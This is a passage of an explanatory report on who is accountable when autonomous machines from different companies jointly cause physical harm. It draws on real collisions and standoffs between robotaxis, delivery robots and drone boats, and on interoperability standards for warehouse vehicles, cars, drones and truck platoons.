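# Accountability when autonomous machines from different companies jointly cause physical harm

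## Joint harm by machines from different companies

An autonomous machine moves and acts without a person steering it. Examples include robotaxis, pavement delivery robots, drones, warehouse vehicles and uncrewed boats. Machines from different companies increasingly work in the same places. Joint harm is injury or damage that results from the interaction of two or more such machines and would not have happened if any one of them had behaved differently.

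Whether a case fits that definition depends mostly on its second half. In joint harm, each machine's behaviour was necessary for the injury and neither was enough alone. If a delivery robot rolls into a pedestrian while a robotaxi drives past, the injury would have happened without the robotaxi, so this is an ordinary accident with one machine. The definition also excludes cases where two machines strike the same person at the same moment, each hard enough to cause the whole injury, because changing only one machine's behaviour would not have prevented it. Few people, however, would want to excuse both companies in such a case.

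Researchers who study software agents have a similar idea. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) defines multi-agent risks as hazards that emerge from the interaction of several agents, including some that are absent when each agent runs alone. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, use "miscoordination" for agents that share a goal but fail to cooperate. The term fits traffic well, because machines from two companies can jointly hurt someone even when both companies designed them to avoid hurting anyone.

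A vendor is a company that makes or supplies an autonomous machine or a working part of one, such as its driving software. An operator is a company that runs the machine in service. One company may do both, but the roles are often split between companies. For example, according to Sherwood News' *Waymo, Lyft, Tesla* (2025), the car rental company Avis was to manage the Dallas fleet of Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company.

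### Where the machines now meet

Waymo had about 4,000 cars in October 2026 and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). *Waymo plans to quintuple fleet to 20,000, Semafor reports* (Collins, 2026) reported that the service operated in 15 US cities and that Waymo aimed to have 8,000 cars by the end of 2026. In California alone, Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in September, about 51,000 a day, according to regulators' data published in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

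Delivery robots are fewer but spreading. Serve Robotics, a US company, had more than 2,000 on American pavements by August 2026, in eight cities including Los Angeles, Chicago and Washington, according to the Taiwanese news report *Serve結盟Grubhub擴大機器人外送版圖 進駐八大美國城市* (商傳媒, 2026). Its competitor Coco Robotics also delivers in Washington, according to WTOP News' *Your next DC food delivery could arrive via a WALL-E like robot* (2026). Both companies also operate in Chicago, where Coco's robots were already on the pavements when Serve began the expansion covered in CBS News' *Serve Robotics expands food delivery robot service to Chicago's South Side* (2026).

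Los Angeles is probably the clearest case of robotaxis and delivery robots working side by side. The city has more than 900 Waymo cars, according to a Bloomberg estimate cited in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026). Serve had 500 robots in 40 of the city's neighbourhoods, according to the Chinese financial news item *Serve Robotics携手Grubhub拓展机器人配送* (中财网, 2026). London may follow, as Waymo has announced plans to carry passengers there, and the delivery platform Deliveroo planned to start using Coco's robots in Canary Wharf in October 2026 (Browning, 2026, *Deliveroo signs exclusive UK robot deal with Coco Robotics*).

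In early 2025, Hammond and colleagues could still describe systems of many interacting AI agents as rare and often highly controlled, with automated warehouses as their example. The numbers above make that description outdated, and no one controls a public street as closely as a warehouse.

### Three arrangements

Machines from different companies can come to interact in at least three ways, and the relationship between the companies is different in each.

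Two independent machines may meet by chance, as when a robotaxi and a delivery robot reach the same crossing. Their companies probably have no contract with each other and have never tested their products together. Unless the machines exchange messages, each has to predict what the other will do from how it moves. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) describes the same problem in a hypothetical collision at sea between a crewless ship and a crewed one. A radio tracking system shows the crew the crewless ship's position, course and speed, but not what it will do next. By the time the crew see that it is not going to turn, they can no longer avoid it.

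A single machine may also combine parts from several vendors. Waymo installs its own driving technology in cars from Jaguar Land Rover and Zeekr. For Uber's planned robotaxi service, Lucid builds the car and Nuro supplies the automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that together do all the driving without a human, at least in set conditions. An uncrewed boat can have one company's hull and another's autonomy software. Because each of these is a single machine, harm it causes meets the definition of joint harm only if the separately supplied parts count as the things that interact. There is good reason to count them, since each vendor controls only its own part and the injury can come from how the parts work together.

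A single machine can depend on many companies. In Porter and colleagues' scenario, a crewless ship loses its link to the remote operator on shore and switches to autonomous operation. Salt has built up on the camera lenses, and the collision-avoidance software cannot classify another vessel from the degraded images. Those who might be blamed include the communications provider, the shipowner who should have had the cameras cleaned, the camera maker, the shipbuilder and the software company. Unlike companies whose machines meet by chance, most of these companies chose to work together and have contracts with each other. Someone also assembled the whole ship and had the chance to test it.

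In a mixed fleet, vehicles from several vendors take their instructions from a shared controller. A warehouse might run three makes of vehicle under one traffic program, which controls which vehicles enter an aisle and which wait. The controller's vendor is therefore another party to any accident. The controller may send an instruction that two makes of vehicle carry out differently, or send a bad instruction to all of them at once. Something like the second failure happened to a single-vendor fleet in Chicago, where a deployment error made several Coco robots reroute simultaneously and block a pavement, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026). Nobody reported an injury. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, imagine a worse case, in which a swarm of machines gets stuck in a jam and runs people over while trying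 to free itself. One advantage of a shared controller is that it may hold a log of the instructions it sent to every vehicle, whereas unconnected machines that meet at a crossing have no such shared record.

### The running example

The following accident is invented. It belongs to the arrangement in which two independent machines meet.

1. Company A's delivery robot crosses a street and reaches the kerb on the far side.
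2. Company B's robotaxi approaches in the lane that the robot is leaving. Its software has predicted that the robot will keep going, up onto the pavement and out of the way.
3. The robot backs off the kerb into the lane.
4. The robotaxi swerves to miss it and knocks down a cyclist.

The cyclist's compensable losses, including medical costs and lost earnings, total $1,000,000. For simplicity, each company is both vendor and operator of its machine, the cyclist was riding lawfully, and the robot and the robotaxi never touched each other.

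Both machines were necessary to the injury, because a change in either one's behaviour would have prevented it. The robotaxi would have had no reason to swerve if the robot had kept moving or stayed on the kerb, and the cyclist would have ridden on if the robotaxi had slowed down on the approach and stopped short. These facts alone do not settle whether each company should pay, or how much, so it does not follow that each owes $500,000.

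### What happened, who must answer, who must pay

After an accident, people often treat three separate questions as one: what happened (investigation), who must answer for it and explain it (accountability), and who must pay (liability).

An investigation produces a reconstruction, a reasoned account of what happened, in what order and why. It can find that the robot's reversal and the robotaxi's swerve were both causes without ranking them. Porter and colleagues use causation in this sense, so a company or machine is causally responsible if it was *a* cause, even if it was not the only or the most important one. They also cite guidance from NHS England, the body that runs England's health service, which advises people investigating patient safety incidents to avoid the word "cause" because readers take it to imply blame and liability. The concern is reasonable, because Company A has less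 reason to help the investigators if it expects every finding about its robot to make it liable for damages.

*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) says that accountability requires engineers to be able to trace an action to the component or process that produced it. They must first decide who is owed an explanation, because regulators, users and affected third parties need it in different forms. In the example, the cyclist may want to know why a robotaxi left its lane. A regulator may want to know whether every other car in the fleet has the same prediction error, and Company B will want to know why the robot reversed. Porter and colleagues hold that an AI system can have tasks but no legal or moral duties, so the duty to explain has to fall on people and institutions.

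A company that causes harm is not always liable for it. In negligence, the most commonly used civil claim in English-speaking legal systems, the victim must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm was of a kind the duty covers. If it was reasonable for the robot to reverse off the kerb, perhaps because a child had stepped in front of it, Company A could be a cause of the cyclist's injury and owe nothing in negligence. Under the strict rules for defective products, a company can also be liable without having been careless.

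So the answers can be different companies. Company B's insurer might pay the cyclist quickly and in full without anyone learning why the robot reversed. The company that pays may also simply be the one that is easiest to prove a case against. In the ship scenario, Porter and colleagues expect a claimant to be tempted to pursue the people responsible for the dirty cameras, because tracing the software's failure to a person or company could be extremely complicated.

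### Why two machines are harder than one

Because Company B's robotaxi swerved for Company A's delivery robot before hitting the cyclist, the evidence is split between two companies. Company A's records may show why the delivery robot reversed, and Company B's may show what the robotaxi's software detected and predicted. Neither set is enough by itself to establish how the machines interacted, both are private, and each company has a large financial incentive to interpret its own records in its favor. If the robotaxi had swerved for a plastic bag, the case would still have been difficult, but one company would have held the important records and only its machine's behavior would have needed explaining.

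There is also no driver to question. After a crash between two ordinary cars, the police can ask each driver what they saw and what they expected the other to do. A driver also gives the law an obvious person to hold responsible, though not always fairly. Porter and colleagues describe human operators as "liability sinks" who absorb the blame for failures further up the chain. Their example is the safety driver in an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018, who alone carried criminal liability despite well-documented engineering failures. That injustice can't arise when there is no driver to blame.

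The hardest part may be that both companies can show that their machines passed their own tests. Hammond and colleagues observe that companies develop and test today's AI systems in isolation, even though the systems will later interact. Company A may have tested its robot among cars that slow down when something enters the road, while Company B may have tested its robotaxi on robots that climb the kerb when they reach it. Both companies can be reporting their results honestly. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) draws on decades of research into industrial disasters to explain that accidents can occur when no component has failed, because safety depends on how the components interact. Components need to pass their own tests, but that alone does not establish that the whole system is safe.

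Kroll and colleagues also criticise the habit of multiplying small failure probabilities together and then ignoring the tiny product. Suppose, for illustration, that the robot reverses off a kerb once in 10,000 crossings and the robotaxi swerves dangerously once in 10,000 encounters with a robot. If the two events were independent, they would coincide once in 100 million encounters. But the robotaxi swerves because the robot reverses, so the correct calculation multiplies the probability of a reversal by the probability of a dangerous swerve given a reversal. If that second probability is one in ten, the events coincide once in 100,000 encounters, a thousand times as often. Company A cannot work out the probability of a swerve given a reversal from its own tests, because it depends on Company B's software, and Company B may never have tested a reversal.

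*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that questions of accountability for AI systems are not categorically different from those that courts have answered for centuries, and that existing rules need adapting rather than replacing. Perlo and colleagues disagree and call for new liability frameworks for highly autonomous physical systems. The running example gives the first view some support. If a human drove each vehicle, the causal structure would be the same, with one backing out, the other swerving and a cyclist falling. Courts have long dealt with such cases, including through joint and several liability, which lets a victim collect the whole sum from any liable party. Yet *Law Proofing the Future* concedes that traditional tools for finding fault falter when the harm may come from an unforeseeable interaction of several subsystems. The cyclist's first obstacle is therefore likely to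 be proving why the robot reversed and what the robotaxi had predicted. Until somebody can show this, a rule for dividing $1,000,000 between the two companies is not much use.

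## How separately built machines cause harm together

Wrong predictions are probably the most familiar way for two machines to jointly hurt someone. In the running example, Company B's robotaxi predicted that the delivery robot would continue up the kerb, but the robot backed into the road. Harm can also begin inside a single machine, when a command or status report between one vendor's hardware and another vendor's software is lost or misread. A machine that stops, reverses or swerves to stay safe can also cause harm if it ends up where the other machine has no time to avoid it. Real accidents tend to combine these mechanisms, and there is often too little published information to separate them.

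### Each machine mispredicts the other

On the evening of 27 December 2024, a Waymo robotaxi turning right in West Hollywood hit a Serve Robotics delivery robot, in a collision much like the running example but without the cyclist. TechCrunch's *A Waymo robotaxi and a Serve delivery robot collided in Los Angeles* (2024) describes a social media video in which the robot crosses the street, reaches the kerb, backs up a little to correct itself and is heading for the ramp when the robotaxi hits it.

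According to Waymo, the robot paused at the kerb, then drove into the turning lane just as the robotaxi entered the intersection. The robotaxi, which had no passenger on board, braked hard and hit the robot at 4 mph. Waymo told TechCrunch that its software had correctly recognised the robot as an inanimate object. The software drives more cautiously around children and pedestrians, so the correct classification may have made it less cautious here, though Waymo did not say so.

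Serve said a remote supervisor had control of the robot at the time, which it described as its normal practice at intersections. It also said none of its robots had collided with a robotaxi before. Neither company gave a concrete answer about who would be liable if a future collision did more damage. Both said they had been in contact to avoid a repeat.

Waymo also reported the crash to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. The published report (NHTSA, 2025) withholds the day and street names, but the month, city and speed match. Waymo wrote in it that the robotaxi had a green light and the robot was crossing against a steady red hand. The robot stopped in the leftmost lane of the street it was crossing, the robotaxi began to turn into the rightmost lane, and the robot started moving again.

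The two accounts differ in some details. Waymo told journalists that the robot had paused at the kerb, but told the regulator that it had stopped in a traffic lane. The robot may have done both. TechCrunch wrote that neither machine was damaged, while Waymo reported damage to both. Waymo's description for the regulator also leaves out the hard braking, the classification and the remote supervisor.

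The robotaxi's software probably predicted from the robot's stop that the robot would stay put, but this is an inference because Waymo has not published what the software predicted. On the robot's side, a human may have made the misjudgement. Serve did not specify whether "control" meant that the supervisor was steering or only watching and able to step in. If the supervisor was steering, the collision was between an autonomous machine and a remote-controlled one.

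A much older collision has a much better explanation. In 2007 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held a race called the Urban Challenge, in which 11 driverless cars shared a closed course in California with each other and with human drivers. MIT's car, Talos, and Cornell's car, Skynet, collided at low speed. Fletcher, Teller and colleagues (2008), in *The MIT–Cornell Collision and Why It Happened*, used the logs of both cars to work out what each one's software had been doing:

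1. Skynet's software detected an obstacle that did not exist. The car braked, reversed, and then sat in an intersection because its software could find no way forward.
2. Talos pulled out to pass. Its software treated anything slower than 3 metres per second (about 7 mph) as a fixed object, because sensor noise often made stationary things seem to move.
3. As Talos came past, Skynet's software found a path and the car moved off at 1.5 metres per second. That was below the threshold, so Talos's software made no prediction of where Skynet was heading.
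4. Skynet's software was ignoring Talos, which was outside the lane boundary that Skynet had drawn for itself. It started tracking Talos as a moving object only one second before the impact.
5. Talos's planner ran out of safe paths 550 milliseconds before the cars touched, which was too late to stop.

Talos would have got past if Skynet had stayed still, and would have given way if Skynet had moved off at more than 3 metres per second. They collided because Skynet moved at a speed in between and had a blind spot. Fletcher and colleagues attributed the collision to "confounding assumptions across the two vehicle architectures". They found a bug that made Talos's map of the lane 3 metres too wide, but regarded most of the other causes as hard trade-offs. For instance, a lower speed threshold for giving way would have made Talos react to walls.

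Talos had a near miss earlier in the same race that is closer to what happened in West Hollywood. It was waiting at a junction for another team's car, Odin, when Odin stopped. Talos's software calculated that Odin was no longer going to arrive, so Talos set off, but Odin did too. Talos braked and turned hard left, and they missed each other. A stopped car's speed doesn't show whether it is giving way or about to go. People usually settle this with a glance. The human drivers in the race told DARPA that they couldn't make eye contact with the robots, so they watched the robots' front wheels instead.

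### A message goes wrong between body and software

When an uncrewed boat runs another company's autonomy software, the software sends commands, such as a heading, a speed or a change of mode, and the boat's systems send back its status. If a command arrives by mistake, or a status report never arrives, the boat can do something neither company intended, even though both companies' parts are working as designed.

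The US Navy had two accidents off California in the summer of 2025, during separate tests. Each involved a boat made by BlackSea Technologies.

In the June accident, support boats were towing BlackSea's drone boats out to sea from a marina near Port Hueneme. The test was mainly of the autonomy software, which came from two competing suppliers, L3Harris and Anduril. The drones' engines were in neutral, and their autonomy was supposed to stay off until they were well away from shore. The journalist Katrina Manson describes what followed in her book *Project Maven*, excerpted in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026). An operator on the dock accidentally sent a message that released the safety lock on one of the boats running L3Harris's software. The boat went into autonomous mode, which required it to keep 80 metres away from everything else. It sped off while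 still under tow, then swung from side to side in front of the towboat.

The towboat capsized and threw its captain into the water. The drone then turned back and sped towards the capsized boat, for reasons that remain unclear. Another captain steered his own boat into the gap, and a third boat's crew pulled the first captain out. This all took about three minutes, and the rescued captain was not seriously injured. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) dates the accident to 23 June and differs only in reporting that the drone hit the support boat.

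A safety investigation blamed the operator's mistaken message. L3Harris said that the operator was not its employee and that its software had shown it could control craft from different manufacturers. Even if both statements are true, they don't settle much, because one mistaken message was enough to start the boat's autonomy while it was under tow, and the captain towing it had no way to take control. The fixes were a physical button that blocks accidental commands and a prominent display of each boat's mode. The second fix suggests that the captain could not easily have seen that the mode had changed.

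During a Navy test in July, one drone boat stalled, and while officials were trying to fix a software fault, another drone boat hit its starboard side, rode over its deck and crashed back into the water. Reuters obtained videos of the collision and reported in August 2025 that the boats came from two competitors, Saronic and BlackSea. The Maritime Executive identified the stalled boat as Saronic's Corsair and the moving one as BlackSea's, based on the boats' appearance. Neither report mentions any injuries.

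Much less is known about the software in the July collision than in the June accident. Reuters reported that L3Harris supplied the autonomy software for some of the vessels in the programme. It also reported that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit indefinitely paused a contract with the company worth nearly $20 million after the collision. Reuters did not report that L3Harris's software was running on either of the boats that collided. The pause is not a finding of fault, and the Pentagon did not answer questions about the reason. L3Harris declined to discuss the contract but said it stood behind the safety of its product.

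The main evidence that a lost or misread message contributed to the July collision comes from one anonymous source, who told Reuters that both accidents resulted from software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software. The Navy, Saronic and BlackSea declined to comment. Nobody has published why the Corsair stalled, whose software was steering the BlackSea boat, whether that software had detected the Corsair, or whether any signal that the Corsair had stopped reached it. Without those facts, the collision could equally be a case of misprediction, in which the moving boat's software predicted that the Corsair would keep going.

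### A safe response creates a hazard

L3Harris's 80-metre safety rule would keep a drone boat clear of other traffic on open water. But the boat could not follow the rule while it was connected to another boat by a tow rope, which was presumably much shorter than 80 metres. Each time it moved to get clear, it pulled on the boat behind.

Skynet's reversal in 2007 was also a precaution. The car reversed as part of its routine for recovering when its path seemed blocked, and the routine ran ten times during the six-hour race, mostly without incident. This time Skynet backed into the spot that Talos was driving towards, and Talos had to brake. In the running example, the delivery robot may have reversed for a similar reason, and the robotaxi's swerve was meant to avoid a collision. In the much worse Überlingen disaster of 2002, two aircraft collided while each crew was following an instruction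 meant to keep them apart.

Two vehicles can stop for each other indefinitely, even though stopping is usually the safest response a road vehicle has. *CoSafe* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes two automated cars on conflicting paths at a junction without traffic lights. If a separate safety system takes over each car, the cars don't crash, but they can end up in a deadlock, each waiting for the other, because neither system can detect enough of the scene to determine which car should go first. Wang and colleagues attribute many safety violations in mixed traffic to "locally reasonable yet jointly incompatible decisions".

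In October 2026, pedestrians in Austin, Texas, filmed a standoff between a Waymo, a Tesla Cybercab and a robotaxi from Amazon's Zoox on a narrow street with parked cars on both sides. According to 快科技's *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁* (2026), the person filming said that the Waymo kept edging forward while the Cybercab tried reversing to let it through, and that several attempts to clear the street failed. The Chinese outlet blamed the three companies' cars having no way to negotiate with each other. Herger (2026), in *First Robotaxi Triell*, calls it the first three-way standoff on film and mentions earlier ones between two cars. He points out that companies trained these vehicles to cope with erratic human drivers, but robotaxis are erratic in different ways.

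Another standoff followed in Austin about a week later. In *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin*, Alvarez (2026) relays the account of a Cybercab passenger, who said that a Waymo turned right into the wrong lane and stopped head-on in front of them. A second Waymo had come up behind. The wrong-lane turn looks like a plain error by one car. The second Waymo was queuing normally, but it took up the space the Cybercab would have needed to back out.

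Nobody reported an injury in either standoff. The evidence consists of videos, photographs and witnesses' posts, which show that rival robotaxis get in each other's way on ordinary streets. They don't show why, and none of the companies has released its cars' logs.

Cars can also fail to coordinate when they all come from one company. *Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination* (2026) cites reports of cars from a single company getting stuck at narrow intersections and in car parks. If two identical cars meet in a symmetrical situation, their software selects the same action, so both wait or both go when one should wait and the other should go. Cars from different companies may instead have conflicting rules about which should go first. A car's software has no advance information about which kind of car it has met, so a rule that works with one kind may fail with the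 other.

### Passing separate tests is not enough

Two cars can each pass their own safety tests and still collide. Suppose that Company B's robotaxi and one from a rival, Company C, approach an unmarked crossing at right angles. Both are the same distance from the crossing and travelling at 10 metres per second (about 22 mph). Each needs half a second to react before its brakes start to work, and can then brake at 5 metres per second squared.

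Braking to a stop takes v²/2a = 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 metres. The car covers another 5 metres during the half-second delay, so its full stopping distance is 15 metres.

Each planner assumes that the other car will yield. This is hard to disprove early, because a driver who intends to give way can wait to brake until 10 metres from the crossing. If each planner waits until the other car has passed that point without slowing, its own car is also 10 metres away, but needs 15 metres to stop. It travels 5 metres before the brakes take effect, brakes over the remaining 5, and enters the crossing at √(10² − 2 × 5 × 5), or about 7 metres per second (16 mph). The other car does the same, and they collide.

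Suppose each company had run two tests and its robotaxi had passed both. In one, a test car approached the crossing and gave way, and the robotaxi drove through safely every time. In the other, an object stood in the crossing in plain view from 50 metres, and the robotaxi stopped with plenty of room.

A test car that never yields would have exposed the fault. After such a test, a company might adopt a more cautious rule and have its robotaxi start to slow at 25 metres unless the other car has already done so. The car would then have 20 metres left after the half-second delay, which is enough to stop gently at the line. What happens at the crossing depends on both companies' rules:

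| | Company C waits until 10 m | Company C slows at 25 m |
|---|---|---|
| **Company B waits until 10 m** | Both enter at about 16 mph and collide | C stops and B drives through |
| **Company B slows at 25 m** | B stops and C drives through | Both stop and neither has priority |

Company B's late rule is harmless when its car meets a cautious rival but dangerous when the rival follows the same rule. Company B can't tell from its own tests which kind of car it will meet. Companies also have an incentive to be less cautious, because the less cautious car gets through first whenever it meets a cautious one.

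The table also supports the best reply to the argument, which is that separate testing can work if the tests include partners that behave badly. A cautious car never collides at this crossing, whatever the other company does. But two cautious cars get stuck, and if each then takes the other's stop as permission to go, both set off together, as Talos and Odin did. Planning for the worst is also much harder when the other machine can do more than go or stop. To be safe against a delivery robot that might reverse off the kerb at any moment, a robotaxi would have to crawl past every robot it saw.

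Researchers have started to build tests with several automated vehicles. According to *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), recent studies show that single-vehicle tests miss critical behaviour that emerges when several vehicles interact. The paper's tool, EVITA, searches for simulated situations that provoke many different interactions, and it found a greater variety than existing methods. Another tool, *STCLocker* (2025), searches for deadlocks, in which vehicles wait for each other. A third, *Drivora* (2026), found a deadlock among three vehicles in a demonstration, which a single-vehicle test could not have revealed.

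In *Drivora*'s tests, however, the same driving system controls every vehicle. A company could run such tests with copies of its own software, but it normally can't get a competitor's. Wang and colleagues did mix driving systems in some experiments. Their roadside unit watches the whole scene and overrides only the cars it judges unsafe. Across seven driving systems on a benchmark of interacting vehicles, it reduced safety violations by 87.8% on average. This is good evidence that a view of the whole scene can prevent accidents that each car's own software does not. However, the method depends on companies sharing their cars' planned paths and letting an outside system take control.

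Even if vendors cooperated fully, the amount of testing would grow quickly. Ten vendors make 45 pairs. If each vendor updates its software monthly and has to test every update against the other nine vendors' machines, that is 10 × 12 × 9 = 1,080 rounds of testing a year. Testing three machines together would add more.

### How thin the record is

Only four of the accidents described here were collisions between autonomous machines from different makers. Two happened in the 2007 race, where Talos also hit a car called Caroline, which its software had taken for a stationary object. The others are the West Hollywood collision and the Navy's collision in July 2025, which The Maritime Executive thought was the first high-profile accident of its kind at sea. The reports on these four mention no injuries. The person in most danger was the towboat captain in the June 2025 accident, which involved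 only one autonomous boat. No published case comes close to the $1,000,000 injury in the running example.

There have probably been other minor collisions. The 2007 race alone produced seven collisions or close calls between robots in about six hours, although those cars were prototypes and DARPA's staff stopped some of them by radio. The West Hollywood collision, the July boat collision and the Austin standoffs all became widely known through videos or photographs, so similar events with no camera nearby may have gone unnoticed. Official data is also hard to search. The form Waymo filed with NHTSA lists what the car hit as "Other, see Narrative", so anyone counting collisions with delivery robots would have to read the descriptions one by one. The AI Incident Database's *Waymo Robotaxi Allegedly Collides With Serve Robotics Delivery Bot in Los Angeles* relies on a single press article.

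Waymo's overall safety figures are weak evidence of how its cars behave around other companies' machines. Alvarez cites company data showing 95% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers over 271 million miles, but most of those miles were presumably driven among people. Encounters between different companies' machines are also quite new. Austin is the only city where Waymo, Zoox and Tesla's Cybercab all operate, according to 快科技, and the Cybercab opened to the public there on 4 September 2026, less than two months before the three-way standoff.

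## What interoperability standards settle and leave open

In the running example, Company B's robotaxi had to use the movement of Company A's delivery robot to predict what the robot would do. An interoperability standard is an agreed format and set of rules for exchanging messages or sharing space. If the two machines had shared one, the robot could have sent the robotaxi information directly.

The simplest thing a complete standard would have to settle is message format, such as which field holds the speed and in what units. It would also have to set how often machines send messages and how old a message can be before it is useless. It would have to define each state, because "stopped" could mean "waiting for you" or "about to go". It would also need rules for which machine goes first and what each machine does when the messages stop.

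The four standards below all cover format in detail, but none contains a full set of rules for which machine goes first. They leave that to a controller, a regulator, a driver or each manufacturer.

### Warehouse vehicles: VDA 5050

VDA 5050 connects warehouse vehicles of different makes to one fleet controller. The German car industry association, VDA, publishes the standard and developed it with the engineering association VDMA. Version 3.0 is the first to take account of robots that plan their own paths, as VDA (2026) announced in April.

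The controller sends each robot an order, which is a list of points to visit and the stretches between them. VDA's *Interface for the Communication between Mobile Robots and a Fleet Control* (2026) gives an example:

1. The controller sends order 1234, which lists five points: f, d, g, b and h. It marks only f, d and g as released.
2. The robot may drive as far as g. It must stop there unless the controller releases more.
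3. The controller sends update 1 to the same order. The update starts at g and releases b and h.

If the update gets lost, the robot stops at g. If the robot loses its connection altogether, it still drives to g. The controller can't take back a stretch it has released. A wireless message might not arrive, so the controller has to assume the robot has already driven there. It can send a cancellation, but VDA regards that as unreliable too.

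This design carefully accounts for a bad network, but it works only if the controller releases the right stretches. VDA expects the controller to direct traffic and clear deadlocks, but leaves the method to the controller's vendor. If a badly programmed controller released the same narrow aisle to two robots from opposite ends, both could follow the standard perfectly and still meet in the middle. Their obstacle sensors would probably stop them, but the standard doesn't cover those either.

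Agreeing on what a message means is also difficult, because a robot can send the same message in different situations. Before entering some areas, a robot must request permission, and it must stay out if no answer comes in time. It deletes the request when it leaves, but also when a person takes over the controls, even if it is still inside. A controller that took every deletion to mean the area was free could send a second robot in while the first is still there. To avoid this, the controller must also check the first robot's operating mode and position, and VDA leaves it to the controller to decide whether other robots can have clearance.

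### Cars: SAE J2735 and signed messages

Cars on a public road have no shared controller, so they broadcast to whoever is nearby. SAE International's *V2X Communications Message Set Dictionary* (2024), usually called J2735, defines the messages for this in the US. V2X means "vehicle to everything". The best known is the basic safety message, which a car normally sends ten times a second. A car waiting at a junction might send the following, decoded here into plain units:

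- message number 41, temporary identity 7F3A09C2
- time: 7,200 milliseconds into the current minute
- latitude, longitude and height, with an estimate of their accuracy
- speed 0.0 metres per second, heading 182 degrees, brakes on
- length 4.8 metres, width 2.0 metres

These core fields describe what the car is doing now. They don't show whether it is about to pull out.

J2735 is a dictionary of messages, and a separate series of SAE standards, J2945, adds requirements on how to use them, according to Iteris' *SAE J2735 DSRC Message Set*. Defining or broadcasting a message doesn't oblige the receiver to do anything. Atanassow, Sjöberg and colleagues (2022), in *Platooning protocol definition and communication strategy*, describe Europe's equivalent system, in which each manufacturer decides how its vehicles use incoming messages and the driver is expected to act on any warning. They expect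 brands to compete on how their vehicles use the messages they receive. So two cars can receive the same valid message and respond quite differently.

Since anyone with a radio could broadcast a false position, each message carries a digital signature. The sender's equipment uses a secret key to calculate the signature from the contents of the message. It also sends a certificate, issued by a trusted authority, which contains a matching public key and limits the kinds of message its holder may sign. The receiver checks the signature with the public key, and the check fails if anyone has changed the message, even by a single digit of the speed.

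A fixed identity would let anyone with a few receivers track a car. Vehicles in the European system therefore change certificates and identity numbers as they drive, according to ENSEMBLE's *Final Version Functional specification for white-label truck* (2022). This protects privacy, but an investigator with a genuine signature may still need help from the certificate's issuer to identify whose car sent it.

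### Drones: ASTM F3548

Drone operators can avoid many conflicts before take-off. The international standards body ASTM sets out how in F3548, its *Standard Specification for UAS Traffic Management (UTM) UAS Service Supplier (USS) Interoperability* (2021). Each operator uses its own traffic service or another company's, and the services compare flight plans.

Suppose one operator wants the airspace between 60 and 90 metres above a street from 14:00 to 14:10. Its service checks a shared directory for other services with flights nearby and requests details from them. A rival's service returns an already accepted flight over the same street, between 80 and 120 metres, from 14:08 to 14:20. The two plans conflict because they overlap by 10 metres of height for two minutes, and sharing even a single point at the same time counts as a conflict.

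The regulator decides which flights have priority and whether flights of equal priority may overlap, and those rules determine who has to change plans. If overlap isn't allowed, an operator's service can't activate a flight that overlaps one already booked, and has to replan it. In practice this seems to favour whoever books first. ASTM acknowledges that the standard sets no requirements for fairness, but the standard requires services to log information that will help in writing them. A revision is in progress, and ASTM's *Revision of F3548-21 Standard Specification for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* lists priority, negotiation and fairness among its topics.

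Under assumptions like those in its safety analysis, ASTM estimates that planning flights so that they stay apart makes a mid-air collision roughly 100 to 1,000 times less likely. The estimate depends mainly on how many operators take part and how often drones stray from their plans. When a drone strays, its service alerts the other services, but the standard, F3548, doesn't cover steering two drones apart in flight, and a company can't claim compliance with it for software that does so.

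### Trucks: ENSEMBLE

ENSEMBLE was an EU-funded project to let trucks of different brands drive in a platoon, a close line in which each truck exchanges messages with its neighbours. Its documents are a proposal for future standards, which the project tested with trucks from seven brands in Spain in September 2021.

A truck joins as follows, according to Atanassow and colleagues:

1. The truck in front broadcasts that it is willing to be followed.
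2. The truck behind checks that the sender really is the truck in front of it, by comparing the broadcast position and length with its own sensors.
3. It sends a request to join. If it hears nothing for half a second it tries again, up to a limit.
4. The front truck accepts, and sends the encryption keys and the new truck's place in the line.
5. Both trucks then send a control message 20 times a second, with their speed, their current and predicted acceleration and, optionally, a reason for slowing down, such as another vehicle cutting in.

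If a truck receives nothing from a neighbour for 150 milliseconds, it starts to separate from that neighbour. At 80 km/h, the truck travels 3.3 metres in that time, which is small compared with the minimum gap of 1.4 seconds, or 31 metres.

An earlier version of ENSEMBLE's system allowed a shorter gap between trucks of 0.8 seconds, or 18 metres, with the driver as the backup if something failed. A safety analysis concluded that drivers would get used to the system and could take more than 2 seconds to react, by which time the truck would have travelled over 44 metres. The partners lengthened the gap and left each driver responsible for the driving, including keeping a safe distance. They also described a version with driverless following trucks, but never built it. ENSEMBLE's rule for who must act when two trucks conflict therefore depends on there being a driver.

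Testing seven brands together revealed problems that no brand was likely to find alone. ENSEMBLE reports that the manufacturers had interpreted one rule in two ways. When the platoon changed, some trucks updated their recorded position and truck count as soon as they received notice of the change, while others waited until they had switched to a new encryption key. The difference didn't affect the platooning in the end, but engineers only patched it for the demonstration and left a permanent fix to a later standard.

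Another weakness was the 150-millisecond limit, because a truck can miss two messages in a row without triggering it. Some information, such as a request to separate, might be in only one of those messages. The request would then be lost even though the sender had sent it correctly and the receiver had followed the timeout rule.

### What each standard provides for an investigator

The four standards differ a lot in what they would leave behind after an accident.

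| | Records | Time | Identity | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
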